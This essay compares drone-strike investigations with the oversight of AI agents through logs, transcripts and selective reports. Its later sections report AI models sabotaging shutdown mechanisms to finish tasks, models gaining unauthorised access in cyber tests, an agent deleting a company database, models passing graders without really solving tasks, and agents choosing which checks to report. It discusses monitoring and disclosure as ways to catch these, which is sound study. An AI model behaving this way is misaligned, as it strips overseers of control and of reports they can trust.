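Said described confirmation bias as interpreting information in a way that supports one assumption, without considering alternatives. In both cases, the viewers had an assumption before they watched the video. The team at Khod expected an attack because of the intercepted calls, and the strike cell in Kabul expected a white Corolla.

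These expectations had some basis. Attackers fired rockets at the airport from the suspect compound less than a day after the strike, so the intelligence about the place seems to have been good. In remarks that Janes reports, Said attributed the failure to how that intelligence was linked to a specific house and a specific car. The video was supposed to check that link, but most of what it showed was as consistent with an aid worker as with a bomber. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) uses the redacted report to list some of the acts that observers counted as evidence of a plot: "gingerly loading" a package, stopping at a Taliban checkpoint, and opening and shutting a gate.

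The Uruzgan crew also treated not seeing weapons as evidence of hidden ones. When the infrared camera showed cold patches on the passengers' chests, the pilot said that men there hid weapons under their clothes. When the air controller asked about mortars, the pilot said they hadn't seen one "yet", and the crew speculated that the passengers might be sitting on the parts. Hathaway and Khan found the same reasoning in the file on a 2015 strike that killed four civilians in Mosul. Nobody had seen weapons at the house, and the reviewers commented that Islamic State fighters avoided showing them. But if seeing a weapon raises the probability of an attack, looking carefully and seeing none must lower it, though perhaps only slightly if fighters are good at hiding weapons.

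Confirmation bias is easy to diagnose after a mistake like this, so direct evidence of it matters. In the Uruzgan case, the same screeners reported a rifle and children within minutes of each other. The crew accepted the report of a rifle, which fit their expectation, and challenged the report of children, which didn't. For Kabul, the public has the investigators' conclusion and a few examples, but no record of how the strike cell handled evidence that contradicted its expectation.

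### Labels that replace the picture

A listener who hears "three vehicles, driving west, 12 km from the village" can judge whether they are a threat. Calling them "a convoy, flanking" adds an intention that nobody had observed and omits the distance and direction that would let the listener question it. The Army later warned in its guidance that words like "flanking" can lead to unfounded assumptions of hostile intent.

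The crew's language became more military during the morning. They first spoke of "individuals" and "guys", then of "MAMs", for military-age males. They also began calling the vehicles "technical trucks", a term for pickups with mounted guns, though they had seen no mounted guns. McHale objected that "MAM" implied every adult man was a combatant and recommended banning the term. General Stanley McChrystal, the top commander in Afghanistan, agreed, although senior Special Forces officers had opposed the ban.

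Observers applied similar labels before other strikes. Before a 2015 strike in Ramadi, they saw someone drag an "unknown heavy object" into a building. Reviewers later concluded that the object was a person of small stature, consistent with a child. In 2016, as Hathaway and Khan recount, planners saw ten children playing near a suspected chemical weapons site in Mosul and classed them as "transient", meaning only passing through. One participant objected that the children probably lived in or beside the compound, given local customs about where children may play. The strike went ahead at night, when the children were supposed to be gone, and reporters later found that it had killed 21 members of a family.

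### How doubt gets lost on the way

Soldiers exchanging fire with an enemy declare "troops in contact", or TIC, and aircraft come to help within minutes. At Khod the captain asked for an "AirTIC", an unofficial Special Forces term for having aircraft nearby in case a fight started. The prefix was soon dropped, and the headquarters that authorised the helicopters recorded a TIC. The helicopter crews took off believing that the team was about to be overrun. After take-off, their lieutenant described two or three technical trucks with heavy weapons and 35–50 Taliban. An hour earlier, the screeners had reported a possible weapon on one man. Some of the lieutenant's description came from intercepted radio traffic, but it no longer showed which parts anyone had seen.

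People who had already heard the label could still misread the video when they watched it themselves. Colonel Gus Benton, the Special Forces commander at Bagram, woke to a call that he remembered as reporting a TIC. He walked into his operations centre, saw vehicles moving on the screen and assumed that they were closing in on Khod. He then phoned Kandahar to press for a strike. When McHale's investigators pointed out an indicator in the corner of the video that showed the vehicles heading south-west, Benton admitted that he had missed it.

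As the messages moved along, doubts about the threat disappeared while doubts about the children grew. This may be partly due to how the pilot understood caution. He told McHale that treating the vehicles as possibly flanking was "the most conservative call", because it kept the troops on the ground safe. One of McHale's investigators, a former brigade commander, said that to him "conservative" meant not firing.

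In signal detection terms, the pilot was biased towards reporting a threat. The captain, who made the decision, was biased the same way, with his own men at risk. When the person reporting and the person deciding both allow for the same danger, that danger is counted twice.

### Eight hours of looking

McKenzie stressed that the Kabul strike "was not a rushed strike", because the cell had followed the car for eight hours while checking what it saw against the intelligence. Air Force Times' *Pentagon reverses itself, calls deadly Kabul strike an error* (2021) quotes him on the "cumulative force" of the day's intelligence. But he also told reporters that the cell had no time to establish a pattern of life, meaning a record of what someone normally does. Both statements can be true, because following a car for eight hours shows what its driver did that day but not whether he loads jugs every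 day.

A little probability shows how confidence can grow without good evidence. Each act that observers see should change the odds of an attack like this:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{act} \mid \text{attacker})}{P(\text{act} \mid \text{aid worker})}$$

If an aid worker is as likely as an attacker to load jugs into a car, seeing someone do it should not change the odds that the person is an attacker, however long anyone watches. Suppose that observers start with odds of 1 to 20, a probability of about 5%, and slightly misjudge ten ordinary acts, treating each as 1.5 times as likely from an attacker as from an aid worker. Together, these small errors multiply the odds by about 58 and leave the observers 74% sure that they are watching an attacker.

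The multiplication also assumes that the acts are independent, which acts on a single errand rarely are. A man who collects jugs will also have to carry, load and unload them, so even if collecting them was mildly suspicious, the other acts shouldn't add to the suspicion.

Extra observers can create the same illusion when they all watch one video. The screeners' commander in Florida doubled every position on the Uruzgan mission, but the added screeners watched the same video as the others. At one point the pilot expected to find that the screeners had already written in the chat what he was about to say. Their agreement would have been much stronger evidence if they'd had a second camera, because everyone watching the one video could mistake the same blur for a rifle.

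Watching for longer helps when it brings a new kind of evidence. The vehicles' turn to the west tested the idea that they were coming to attack, and the screeners and several officers at Kandahar revised their views in response. But the crew interpreted both driving towards Khod and driving away from it as hostile, the first as an attack and the second as flanking. When an investigator asked the air controller what the travellers could have done to avoid the strike, the controller said they could have gone north.

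### Who or what was at fault?

McHale listed four causes of the Uruzgan strike: ineffective command posts, the Predator crew's actions, the captain's decision and ill-defined terminology. He criticised the crew most harshly. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) quotes him as calling their reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional" and saying that they "ignored or downplayed" signs that the vehicles were not an attacking force. Otto accepted the same basic sequence of events but thought that McHale had overstated the crew's importance, given the other causes. Holder also favours an organisational explanation, and argues that the vivid transcript has made readers focus too much on the crew.

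*US Air Force Statement on Civilian Casualty Incident* (2010) pointed to problems among ground units and command centres as well as the Air Force's own crew. The Air Force had an interest in spreading the blame, but McHale's file supports much of this account. The officer running the Kandahar centre overnight had been in the post for three weeks. He made no log entry for two hours after 5:36, and all three of his senior officers were asleep. When the day staff reached the right conclusion, they had no quick way to tell the captain, whose satellite radio was probably off to save its batteries. They would have had to message the drone crew, who would radio the air controller, who would ask the captain to switch on a satellite phone.

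It's hard to say whether better reporting by the crew would have prevented the strike. The captain already knew about possible children, and his controller had heard the pilot say he couldn't tell where the vehicles were going. But a blunt message that the vehicles were too far away to be flanking would have contradicted the captain's main reason for striking. I don't think the crew's conduct and the command posts' failures should be ranked against each other.

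 Either group might have stopped the strike by doing its job well.

The argument over the Kabul strike is about the method as well as the people involved. Said found no violation of the law of war. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), he attributed the deaths to "execution errors" together with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. He interviewed 29 people, including 22 directly involved in the strike, and judged that their conclusion was wrong but not unreasonable given the information they had.

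Critics think this places too little blame on the method. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* contrasts the strike with a checkpoint gunner's split-second error. It argues that drone strikes rely on techniques the military has refined over many years, so a failure raises questions about those techniques. The Intercept (2021) called the evidence behind such strikes "often razor thin". Holder's *Compliance Trap* (2022) criticizes the assumption that civilian deaths are acceptable so long as a strike complies with the law.

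Said's finding partly supports the critics. If trained people can reason acceptably from eight hours of video and still kill a family, replacing the people won't fix much. Better judgement also could not have removed one limit at Uruzgan, where the screeners were right about the children and the route but reported that there were no women in the vehicles. Military officers make the fair point, reported in the Los Angeles Times article on the 2011 strike that killed two Americans, that drone video has greatly improved their ability to tell friend from foe. A flawed method can still be better than the alternatives, but judging whether this one is would take figures on how often each fails.

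### What the investigators wanted to change

Said made three recommendations for strikes in cities under time pressure:

- Strike cells should adopt procedures that reduce the risk of confirmation bias.
- They should share more of the overall picture, both within the cell and with supporting teams elsewhere.
- The military should review how it checks for civilians before a strike.

He said the first two were meant to provide a better cross-check, in which people ask what they are seeing and what else it could be. In Kabul, that question might have led someone to consider what an aid organisation's staff would carry in and out of its office. At Uruzgan, the screeners and the lawyer were already asking it, but their answers had no route to the captain, and a designated sceptic would have been of little use if the pilot could still filter out what the sceptic said.

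The third recommendation deals with a separate error. Even if the Corolla had carried a bomb, the strike cell would have been wrong about who was in the courtyard. Observers concentrating on a car can easily miss a child at the edge of the picture, so it makes sense to give someone the sole task of looking for civilians, though Said's public summary doesn't go into that much detail.

After Uruzgan, McChrystal reprimanded four officers and admonished two others. He also ordered standard terminology, training based on case studies, and a team to evaluate and train command posts in the field. The mistaken strike in Kabul eleven years later doesn't by itself show that these changes failed, since nobody knows how many similar strikes they prevented.

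### What can two failures prove?

Investigators examined these strikes because they went wrong. According to Geographical Imaginations, coalition aircraft released 5,102 weapons in Afghanistan in 2010, 278 of them from drones. Crews in some of the successful strikes may also have said "convoy", argued with screeners and hoped for permission to fire. If those habits were just as common when crews identified the target correctly, they would explain less about the misreadings than they seem to. The investigations also leave out cases in which a screener's doubt reached the commander and nobody fired.

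These two failures show that hours of watching, several observers and a live video link don't guarantee a correct identification. We can also use the Uruzgan file to trace how a particular message changed or disappeared, which doesn't require a comparison group. But we can't tell from two cases how often identifications are wrong, or how much any one change would reduce that rate.

The best figures across many strikes come from Hathaway and Khan. They analysed US military assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had judged just over 200 of the reports credible. New York Times reporters also investigated on the ground, at the sites of 60 of the credible incidents and about three dozen that the military had rejected or not yet assessed. The two sources give quite different pictures:

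| | Cases the military judged credible | Sites that reporters visited |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentified target | 4% | 17% |
| Failure to detect civilians | About 20% | 37% |
| Children killed or injured | 27% | 62% |

These are shares of strikes that harmed civilians, not of all strikes, so they don't show how often crews misidentify targets. They also cover crewed aircraft as well as drones, and the visited sites weren't a random sample. Four per cent of 200 is only about eight cases. Still, misidentification seems to cause a minority of civilian deaths. Failing to notice civilians near a target seems to be a more common cause, and the Kabul strike involved both errors.

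The military's figures may be lower partly because of how it investigates. Its reviewers relied heavily on strike video, and more than half of the cases they accepted involved someone entering the frame after the weapon's release, a kind of mistake that video records well. Those cases accounted for only 10% of the casualties the military acknowledged. A family inside a building doesn't appear on the video before the strike, and smoke may hide the bodies afterwards. In all the records, Hathaway and Khan found only one incident in which US military officials had visited the site to collect evidence.

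## What can a full transcript still leave out?

Much of what outsiders know about the Uruzgan drone crew comes from the transcript of their conversations, which covers about five hours and has hardly any redactions. Books on drone warfare by Grégoire Chamayou and Andrew Cockburn quote it at length, and the documentary *National Bird* used it to re-enact the morning of the strike. Holder examined how the military compiled the transcript and how readers have interpreted it. He values it as a detailed record of the crew's work, but thinks it gives a misleading picture of the strike.

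The military merged two recordings to make the transcript. The intercom in the crew's room in Nevada picked up the pilot, the camera operator, the intelligence coordinator and a safety observer (an off-duty pilot who joins a crew when it may have to fire). The radio channel carried the pilot's exchanges with the air controller at Khod and with other aircraft. Together they capture everything the crew said and heard, but only fragments of what everyone else said. The transcript includes what the air controller said to the crew but not what he said to his captain. It includes the screeners' typed messages only if someone in the room read them aloud, and it omits the discussion among officers at Kandahar. It also gives the same label to the two camera operators who worked that morning, so the label doesn't show which of them is speaking.

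Readers of the transcript can follow the morning as if they were in the room. They see the crew remark that a truck would make a "beautiful target", but the transcript doesn't show them that the colonel at Bagram misread the screen. Holder objects on this basis to blaming a few people for what a large organisation did. By one estimate he cites, keeping a Predator or Reaper flying for 24 hours takes about 210 people. The crew also seemed surprised by the decision to strike, which suggests that they had little part in making it.

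The transcript can't explain all of the blame, though, because McHale's team also had 57 interviews when he singled out the crew. The distortion was probably worst among the public, who had the transcript for about a year before the military released the interviews.

The military also chooses which conversations to transcribe. Holder, Elsey and colleagues (2022), in *Doing the Organization's Work*, found that the military records huge amounts of audio and video but usually transcribes them only to investigate possible harm to civilians. As a result, there are few transcripts of uneventful drone missions for comparison. NASA, by contrast, tries to transcribe as much talk about its missions as it can.

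### "Remember, Killchain!"

At 8:45, a minute before the helicopters fired, the camera operator told the coordinator, "Remember, Killchain!" The coordinator said he would. In military writing, the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to destroying it, or the time those steps take. Cockburn, whose book is called *Kill Chain*, introduced the exchange as a reminder to focus on the business at hand. To a reader who knows what happens next, it sounds like an urge to strike.

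Holder points out several problems with this reading. The coordinator had no part in targeting. The helicopters were going to strike first, and the drone crew expected to fire only if people fled. The kill chain should ideally take less than ten minutes, but the crew had already been watching the vehicles for more than three hours, so it is unclear why anyone would bring it up then.

McHale's investigators didn't understand the remark either, so they asked the safety observer. He explained that when events were moving fast, crews typed "kill chain" into the chat room to keep the screen clear by telling everyone to stop posting anything unrelated to the mission. The experienced camera operator was teasing a younger colleague about remembering to do it.

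Nobody could have worked this out from the transcript. The transcriber may have made it harder by writing the phrase as one capitalised word with an exclamation mark, since the military's own documents use two ordinary words. Without the audio, readers can't check the tone.

The sociologist Egon Bittner warned against this kind of mistake in 1965. He advised people who study organisations to look at how members use the organisation's terms, rather than rely on the terms' "obvious or conspicuous meaning". The conspicuous meaning of "kill chain" is the one an outsider would find in an official document. The error is hard for the outsider to notice because the official definition seems to fit a strike well.

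The safety observer was in the crew under investigation, so he had a reason to offer an innocent explanation. But his account fits the facts better, and anyone with the chat log could check it by looking for the phrase shortly after 8:45. Still, it explains only the "Killchain" remark. The crew had repeatedly talked about wanting to fire, so a reader who misunderstood that remark could still be right that they were eager to.

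### Who gets to explain the evidence?

When outsiders need an insider to explain a record, the insider gains a lot of power over what the record seems to show. *Unprofessional vision?*, by Elsey, Holder and colleagues, describes a long dispute about this. In 1991 a bystander filmed Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King, a Black motorist. At the officers' trial, their lawyers had police experts take the jury through the video frame by frame and present the beating as a controlled use of force against a dangerous suspect. The jury acquitted the officers.

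Charles Goodwin, who studied the trial, called what the experts were teaching "professional vision", the ways of seeing that people learn through their work. In his account, both sides gave the blurry footage its meaning by highlighting some details and putting them into categories. Michael Lynch, a sociologist, thinks Goodwin conceded too much to the defence. In Lynch's view, the experts built an account afterwards that suited the defence, rather than recovering how the officers saw King at the time, and ordinary jurors were entitled to recognise a beating without professional help. But he also says that video provides "a surplus of materials" for competing versions, and that someone always has to say what it shows.

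The safety observer and the police experts both gave outsiders an insider's interpretation. Someone could check the observer's claim about a chat room, whereas the experts asked jurors to reinterpret blows they could already see. With an AI agent, the insider is often the company that built it. An overseer can reasonably ask the company for an explanation it can test against something outside the transcript, such as an entry in another system's log.

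### Words and facts an overseer may lack

Many ordinary programming terms have alarming everyday meanings. An agent that reports "killing two orphaned children" has probably shut down two leftover programs. Routine actions can look bad too. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), honest agents often had to change firewall settings to reach a database, and those changes caused almost all the false alarms from a model that judged their work step by step.

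A command can sound safer than it is. "Staging" usually means a test copy of a system, so deleting a staging volume sounds safe. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* quotes an agent's account of doing this. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and hadn't checked whether other environments shared the volume. An overseer reading the command as it ran would also have needed to know whether the volume was shared, and that information was in the hosting company's system.

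A crash can leave a similar gap. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes an agent that asks a code-hosting service to merge a change. The service merges it, but the agent's process dies before it records the reply. The record now contains a request and no result, and would look the same if the merge had never happened.

Some models also use words in their reasoning that have no settled meaning. The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview with Bronson Schoen of the safety lab Apollo Research, mentions "watchers" and "illusions". During training, such words become more common faster on ordinary science questions than on tests of alignment, and their meaning shifts with the context, so a model that writes about watchers may not be worried about surveillance. OpenAI found that some models' reasoning made it hard to tell even whether the model thought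 it was in an alignment test. (Whether a model's stated reasoning reflects what drives its behaviour is a further problem.) Bittner's advice to study how people use a term helps less here, because models may not use these words consistently enough for anyone to learn what they mean.

Instructions can also come from outside the session. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) notes that an agent's objective usually sits in a prompt, its rules in code or a system message, and its outputs in a database. The paper adds that the rules can change during a run. Agents also accumulate context over long periods, and Foster (2026) points out in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that this makes them harder to audit.

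Suppose the theatre's agent keeps a memory file containing the line "same address and same initial means duplicate". The line will appear in the transcript when the agent loads the file, but the manager may not be able to tell whether it came from a colleague's instruction in March or a guess the agent made then. If it was an instruction, the agent merged the Martins by following a bad rule it had been given, rather than one it had made up.

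### Several agents in one line of text

Now suppose the theatre uses two agents. One copies the subscriber list at 2:00 and sends the copy to the printer at 2:10. The other notices the Martin mistake and restores the daughter's subscription at 2:05. The printer receives the old list, but a combined transcript shows the restoration just before the sending, so it looks as if the printer received the corrected one.

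*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) sets out which events have a definite order. One event comes before another if the same agent did them in that order, if the first is the sending of a message and the second is its receipt, or if a chain of such steps connects them. Any other pair has no order that follows from the agents' own steps and messages. If two agents each take *n* steps without exchanging messages, the number of possible sequences is

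$$\binom{2n}{n} = \frac{(2n)!}{n!\,n!}$$

If two agents take ten steps each, their steps can be interleaved in 184,756 ways, and a transcript shows one of them. Accurate timestamps would show which one happened, but the manager would still have to work out which version of the list the first agent used. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) therefore distinguishes a log of what happened from a graph of which steps depended on which.

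A full transcript may not show which agent acted. According to *ExecWeave* (2026), an agent may share a process with a second agent it started, and two agents may issue commands through the same program. A record that names only the program can't distinguish between them, just as the Uruzgan transcript uses a single label for two camera operators. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) finds that records of communication between agents need extra information to link each event to the agents involved. The problem is worse when the agents belong to different organisations. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn of failures between such agents that no single organisation's controls can reach. Like the drone crew's transcript, each organisation's record might also contain only its own side of the conversation.

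*Beyond Corrected Memory* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such gaps matter. In one example, an agent had to restore a secure encryption setting and keep it on until a deadline. The records of two runs show the same repair, but in one run a later change undid it. Anyone who sees only the repair will judge both runs the same way.

The researchers built 450 pairs of runs from three benchmarks. People who judged the full records found that in 398 of the pairs, one run had met its obligation and the other had violated it. The researchers then removed one kind of evidence from both records in each pair.

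| What the removed evidence showed | Pairs whose records became identical |
|---|---|
| Whether an agent received a message | 69 of 80 |
| Whether an action relied on a piece of information | 65 of 79 |
| Whether the agent that acted had the authority to | 68 of 81 |
| Whether the rules allowed an older version | 57 of 76 |
| Whether a repair still held at the deadline | 69 of 82 |

After the evidence was removed, 328 of the 398 pairs (82.4%) were identical, up from four. Restoring it made 321 of those pairs distinguishable again. Even a very capable overseer must give two runs with identical records the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them. Yu and colleagues recommend a third verdict, "undetermined", for when the record supports neither conclusion.

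The researchers removed the evidence on purpose in the test that produced the 82.4% figure, so their study of 360 ordinary runs is a better guide to how often ordinary logs fail. Annotators found violations in 43 of those runs and none in 288, and couldn't decide about the other 29, or 8%. Most of the logs were therefore enough to reach a verdict on the particular obligations studied.

### Readings that people later revised

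Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models received a warning that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Some sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, which looks like self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a more mundane explanation. The researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and found that the model was trying to finish the maths. It had instructions to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown, but it wasn't clear which mattered more.

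The researchers tested this explanation by changing the instructions, with 1,000 runs for each version. With no advance instruction about shutdown, the model complied immediately in 7% of runs, by a strict measure that counted even a look at the files as non-compliance. Telling it beforehand to allow a shutdown raised compliance to 84%. Adding that this took priority over everything else raised it to 100%, and it stayed there when the researchers said they would wipe the model and replace it. Nobody could rerun the morning at Uruzgan with different orders, but rerunning an agent can do some of what the safety observer did for McHale.

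The new explanation is still disputed. One commenter objected that resisting shutdown to finish a task is the kind of reasoning that worries people, and that a model may drop it when told to but still apply it elsewhere. The researchers didn't rule out self-preservation, and Palisade's clarified instructions didn't completely remove the behaviour. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials and thirteen models, several of which sometimes subverted the shutdown to complete their task. Because both groups now connect the behaviour to unfinished work, much of the remaining disagreement is about how alarming that is.

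An innocent reading can also be wrong. *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, by noze, describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. When Anthropic disclosed three of them in July 2026, it mainly blamed the test software and how people had run it. Its later assessment contradicted that explanation.

### What people have found by reading transcripts

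A summary would usually have been worse in these cases. Without the Uruzgan transcript and the rest of McHale's file, the public wouldn't know how the screeners' report of children became a report of one adolescent. Transcripts have also exposed many faults in tests of AI agents, where the usual summary is a pass or a fail.

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied 13 agents on τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which agents handle requests from simulated airline customers. Its pass^5 score measures reliability as the average chance that an agent gets a task right five times in a row. The researchers looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which more capable agents did worse. They had AI models compare the full records with the official answers, then checked each task by hand.

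Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Excluding these tasks raised the average pass^5 score from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Those averages imply that the agents scored only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks. Dropping any 25 tasks with such low scores would have roughly doubled the average, even if the tasks were hard but not faulty. The manual check is better evidence that they were faulty, as is the fact that Cuadron and colleagues had found many of the same errors in 2025.

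The records also showed differences between agents with similar scores. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash looked about equally reliable, but on 13 tasks in which the customer pushed for an exception to the rules, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has used transcripts to find undeserved passes. In one test, GPT-4o was supposed to make a server hang by exploiting a particular software flaw. It flooded the server with random data instead, and the automatic grader counted this as a pass. On a set of 498 coding tasks, o4-mini passed five with changes that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the problem.

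The people who found these faults knew things that weren't in the transcripts: the airline's policy, the official answers or the purpose of the test. CAISI also caught o3 looking up the newest version of some code, which is normal for a working programmer and counts as cheating only because that version contained the fix the model had to write. Kirgis and colleagues likewise say a reader needs an agent's full instructions to judge whether it cheated. Those instructions can be hard to reconstruct, because the benchmark, the software around the model and the model's provider may each supply part of them.

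Reading long transcripts by hand is slow, and CAISI warns that spot checks may miss rare behaviour, so both teams used models to search the transcripts. Those models can misread what they search. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for a particular behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than doing the task. CAISI had people confirm every successful case of cheating it reported, but accepts that its search may have missed others.

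After several cases of cheating, Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* requires a full record of every passing run. Transcribing only after something has visibly gone wrong, as the military usually does, would have missed those cases because the runs looked like successes.

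## How should an overseer reason about evidence that has been selected?

The drone missions that the military transcribes are mostly ones that may have harmed civilians. Someone who read only those transcripts would think that most missions go badly, but a reader who knows how the military chooses them can allow for that. Overseers of agents also need to know how the evidence they see was selected. If an agent reports that three tests passed, the overseer needs to know how many it ran, because the report is good news if it ran only three but means almost nothing if it ran thirty and mentioned only three.

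Economists have studied this problem for decades, usually with a salesman or a prosecutor in the agent's place. Many of their models assume that the person receiving the evidence reasons perfectly. No overseer does, but the assumption helps to separate the information missing from a view from the information an overseer fails to extract from it.

### Which of two views is better?

A view works like a mathematical function that takes what happened and returns what the overseer sees. One such function might keep the name of each tool that the theatre's agent used and drop the contents. Another might draw 20 subscriber entries at random, so the same events can produce different views. An overseer who sees a particular view should update the odds of a fault by the same rule as the odds of an attack in the Kabul example. Here the multiplier is the probability of seeing this view if the work is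 faulty, divided by the probability of seeing it if the work is good.

The probability that an overseer sees a particular view can differ a lot from the probability of the events in it. A passing test may be strong evidence that an agent's work is correct, but the agent's report of a passing test is weak evidence because the agent would have found one to report whether or not the work was correct.

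In 1953 the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one view is at least as good as another for every purpose. Let θ be the thing the overseer wants to know, such as whether the work is good or faulty. A wide view shows *y* with probability *P*(*y* | θ), and a narrower one shows *z* with probability *Q*(*z* | θ). The narrower view is a *garbling* of the wide one if some rule *g* turns *y* into *z* without any further knowledge of θ. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) gives the definition in symbols:

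$$Q(z \mid \theta) = \sum_y g(z \mid y)\, P(y \mid \theta)$$

Blackwell's theorem, as *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) states it, is that every decision maker prefers *P* to *Q* exactly when *Q* is a garbling of *P*. ("Prefers" includes being indifferent.)

Half of the theorem is easy to prove. An overseer with the full log can write the summary themselves, adding random noise if the rule calls for it, and then do whatever they would have done with the summary alone. The log therefore can't leave an ideal overseer worse off. The harder half is that if the summary is not a garbling of the log, the summary is more useful for some decision. This can happen when the summary draws on something outside the log. For example, if the log records only that an edit succeeded, and the agent's summary mentions that the two Martins had different birth dates, the manager is better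 off with the summary.

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains that Blackwell's standard ranks one view above another only if the first is more useful for every decision problem. Many pairs of views therefore have no ranking. Most overseers, however, have only one or two decision problems.

The theorem also assumes that reading takes no time or effort. Suppose a log has 3,000 lines, only one of which shows the mistake, and the manager has time to read 300. Reading at random gives a 10% chance of finding it. A summary that mentions the line 60% of the time is much better for this manager, although it is a garbling of the log and an ideal overseer would never prefer it to the full log. More material can also distract real people, as extra screens distracted the prison guards, whereas an ideal reasoner could ignore it.

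### Three passes out of ten

Suppose an agent has done 100 runs of some task, and 20 are faulty. The overseer knows how many are faulty but not which ones. Ten independent checks are available for each run. Each check passes with probability 0.95 if the run is good and 0.6 if it is faulty.

The overseer picks three of the ten checks at random for one run, and all three pass. The odds of a fault start at 20 to 80, or 0.25, and become

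$$0.25 \times \left(\frac{0.6}{0.95}\right)^3 \approx 0.063$$

which is a probability of about 5.9%. Three passes have removed most of the risk.

Now suppose that the agent runs all ten checks and reports three that passed. A good run will almost certainly have at least three passes, but a faulty run will too with a probability of 98.8%, because six of its checks pass on average. The odds of a fault become 0.25 × 0.988, so its probability falls only from 20% to about 19.8%, and the overseer has learned almost nothing.

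The report in both cases could be the same sentence: "Checks 2, 5 and 9 passed." It is true both times, and rerunning the three checks would confirm it. The difference lies in how many chances the agent had to find three passes:

| Checks the agent ran | Chance of a fault after it reports three passes |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5.9% |
| 4 | 10.8% |
| 5 | 14.6% |
| 7 | 18.4% |
| 10 | 19.8% |

Even two spare checks undo most of the benefit. Requiring a longer report reduces the risk, but slowly. If the format required the agent to show eight passes out of ten, a complete report would leave a risk of 4.1%, slightly lower than with three random passes. If it required seven, the risk would be 8.7%.

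Blackwell's theorem doesn't rank these two views. Random checks are better for almost any practical purpose. But on the rare faulty run where the agent can't find three passes, its failure to report them practically proves the fault, while three random failures would still leave a 0.8% chance that the run was good. An overseer who rejects work only when 99.9% sure it is faulty would therefore be better off with the agent's selection.

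### Why silence can give the game away

An overseer who knows that the agent wants approval can sometimes draw conclusions from what the agent leaves out. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of apples in boxes that hold up to 100. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If he says a box contains at least six apples, the buyer should conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty. A seller who expects buyers to reason this way does best by stating the true number, even when it is low.

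The same reasoning applies to the agent if it can choose whether to reveal its total number of passes. At first, the overseer assumes that a silent agent had an average run, with a 20% risk. Runs with nine or ten passes have a much lower risk, so the agent reveals them. Eight passes mean a 29% risk, so an agent with eight stays silent. But once the overseer can infer that a silent agent had fewer than nine passes, it puts the risk at 73%, and an agent with eight passes does better to reveal them.

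| Passes out of ten | Chance of a fault, if the agent reveals this | Chance of a fault among runs with fewer passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3% | 38% |
| 9 | 3% | 73% |
| 8 | 29% | 95% |
| 7 | 84% | 99% |

This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst runs have nothing to gain from disclosure. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version for a salesman with several pieces of data. If the buyer assumes that anything withheld is as bad as it could be, the salesman discloses everything that matters.

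This result is attractive because it needs no inspector and no honest seller, but it depends on several other assumptions. Grossman assumes that buyers can check claims cheaply after the sale, that making a claim costs almost nothing, and that buyers know the seller knows the facts. His example of a claim that can't be checked this way is a doctor's statement "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". "The list is clean" has the same weakness. Milgrom adds that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". An overseer often can't, because an agent may have run a check and left no trace of it, or never run it at all. Silence about a check that wasn't run shouldn't count against the agent.

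Unravelling also fails when the receiver has limited attention. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only *k* of the salesman's *N* pieces of data. In one equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing only its own strategy, the salesman reports the *k* most favourable pieces. The buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. The buyer isn't fooled but still can't work out what the other pieces were, which is why three passes chosen from ten leave the risk at 19.8%.

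A second source with the opposite goal can recover some of the loss. Suppose a critic searches the same ten results for three failures. It will find them in 83% of faulty runs but only 1.2% of good ones. If it succeeds, the risk that the run is faulty rises to about 95%, and if it fails, the risk falls to about 4%. The critic's selection is useful because failures are rare in good runs. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) studies opposed advocates who each choose what to disclose to a receiver who simply averages what they are shown. For an agent, the critic might be a monitoring model, provided that it sees all ten results and is actually trying to find failures.

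### Do people make the correction?

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on selected evidence with 414 students. A sender saw whether an urn was red or yellow, and saw some lettered balls drawn from it. The letter A was on 45% of the balls in the red urn and 10% in the yellow one. The sender could show the receiver up to one or up to three of the drawn balls, and earned more the more strongly the receiver believed the urn was red. The receiver earned more for an accurate guess. Both knew how many balls the sender had to choose from.

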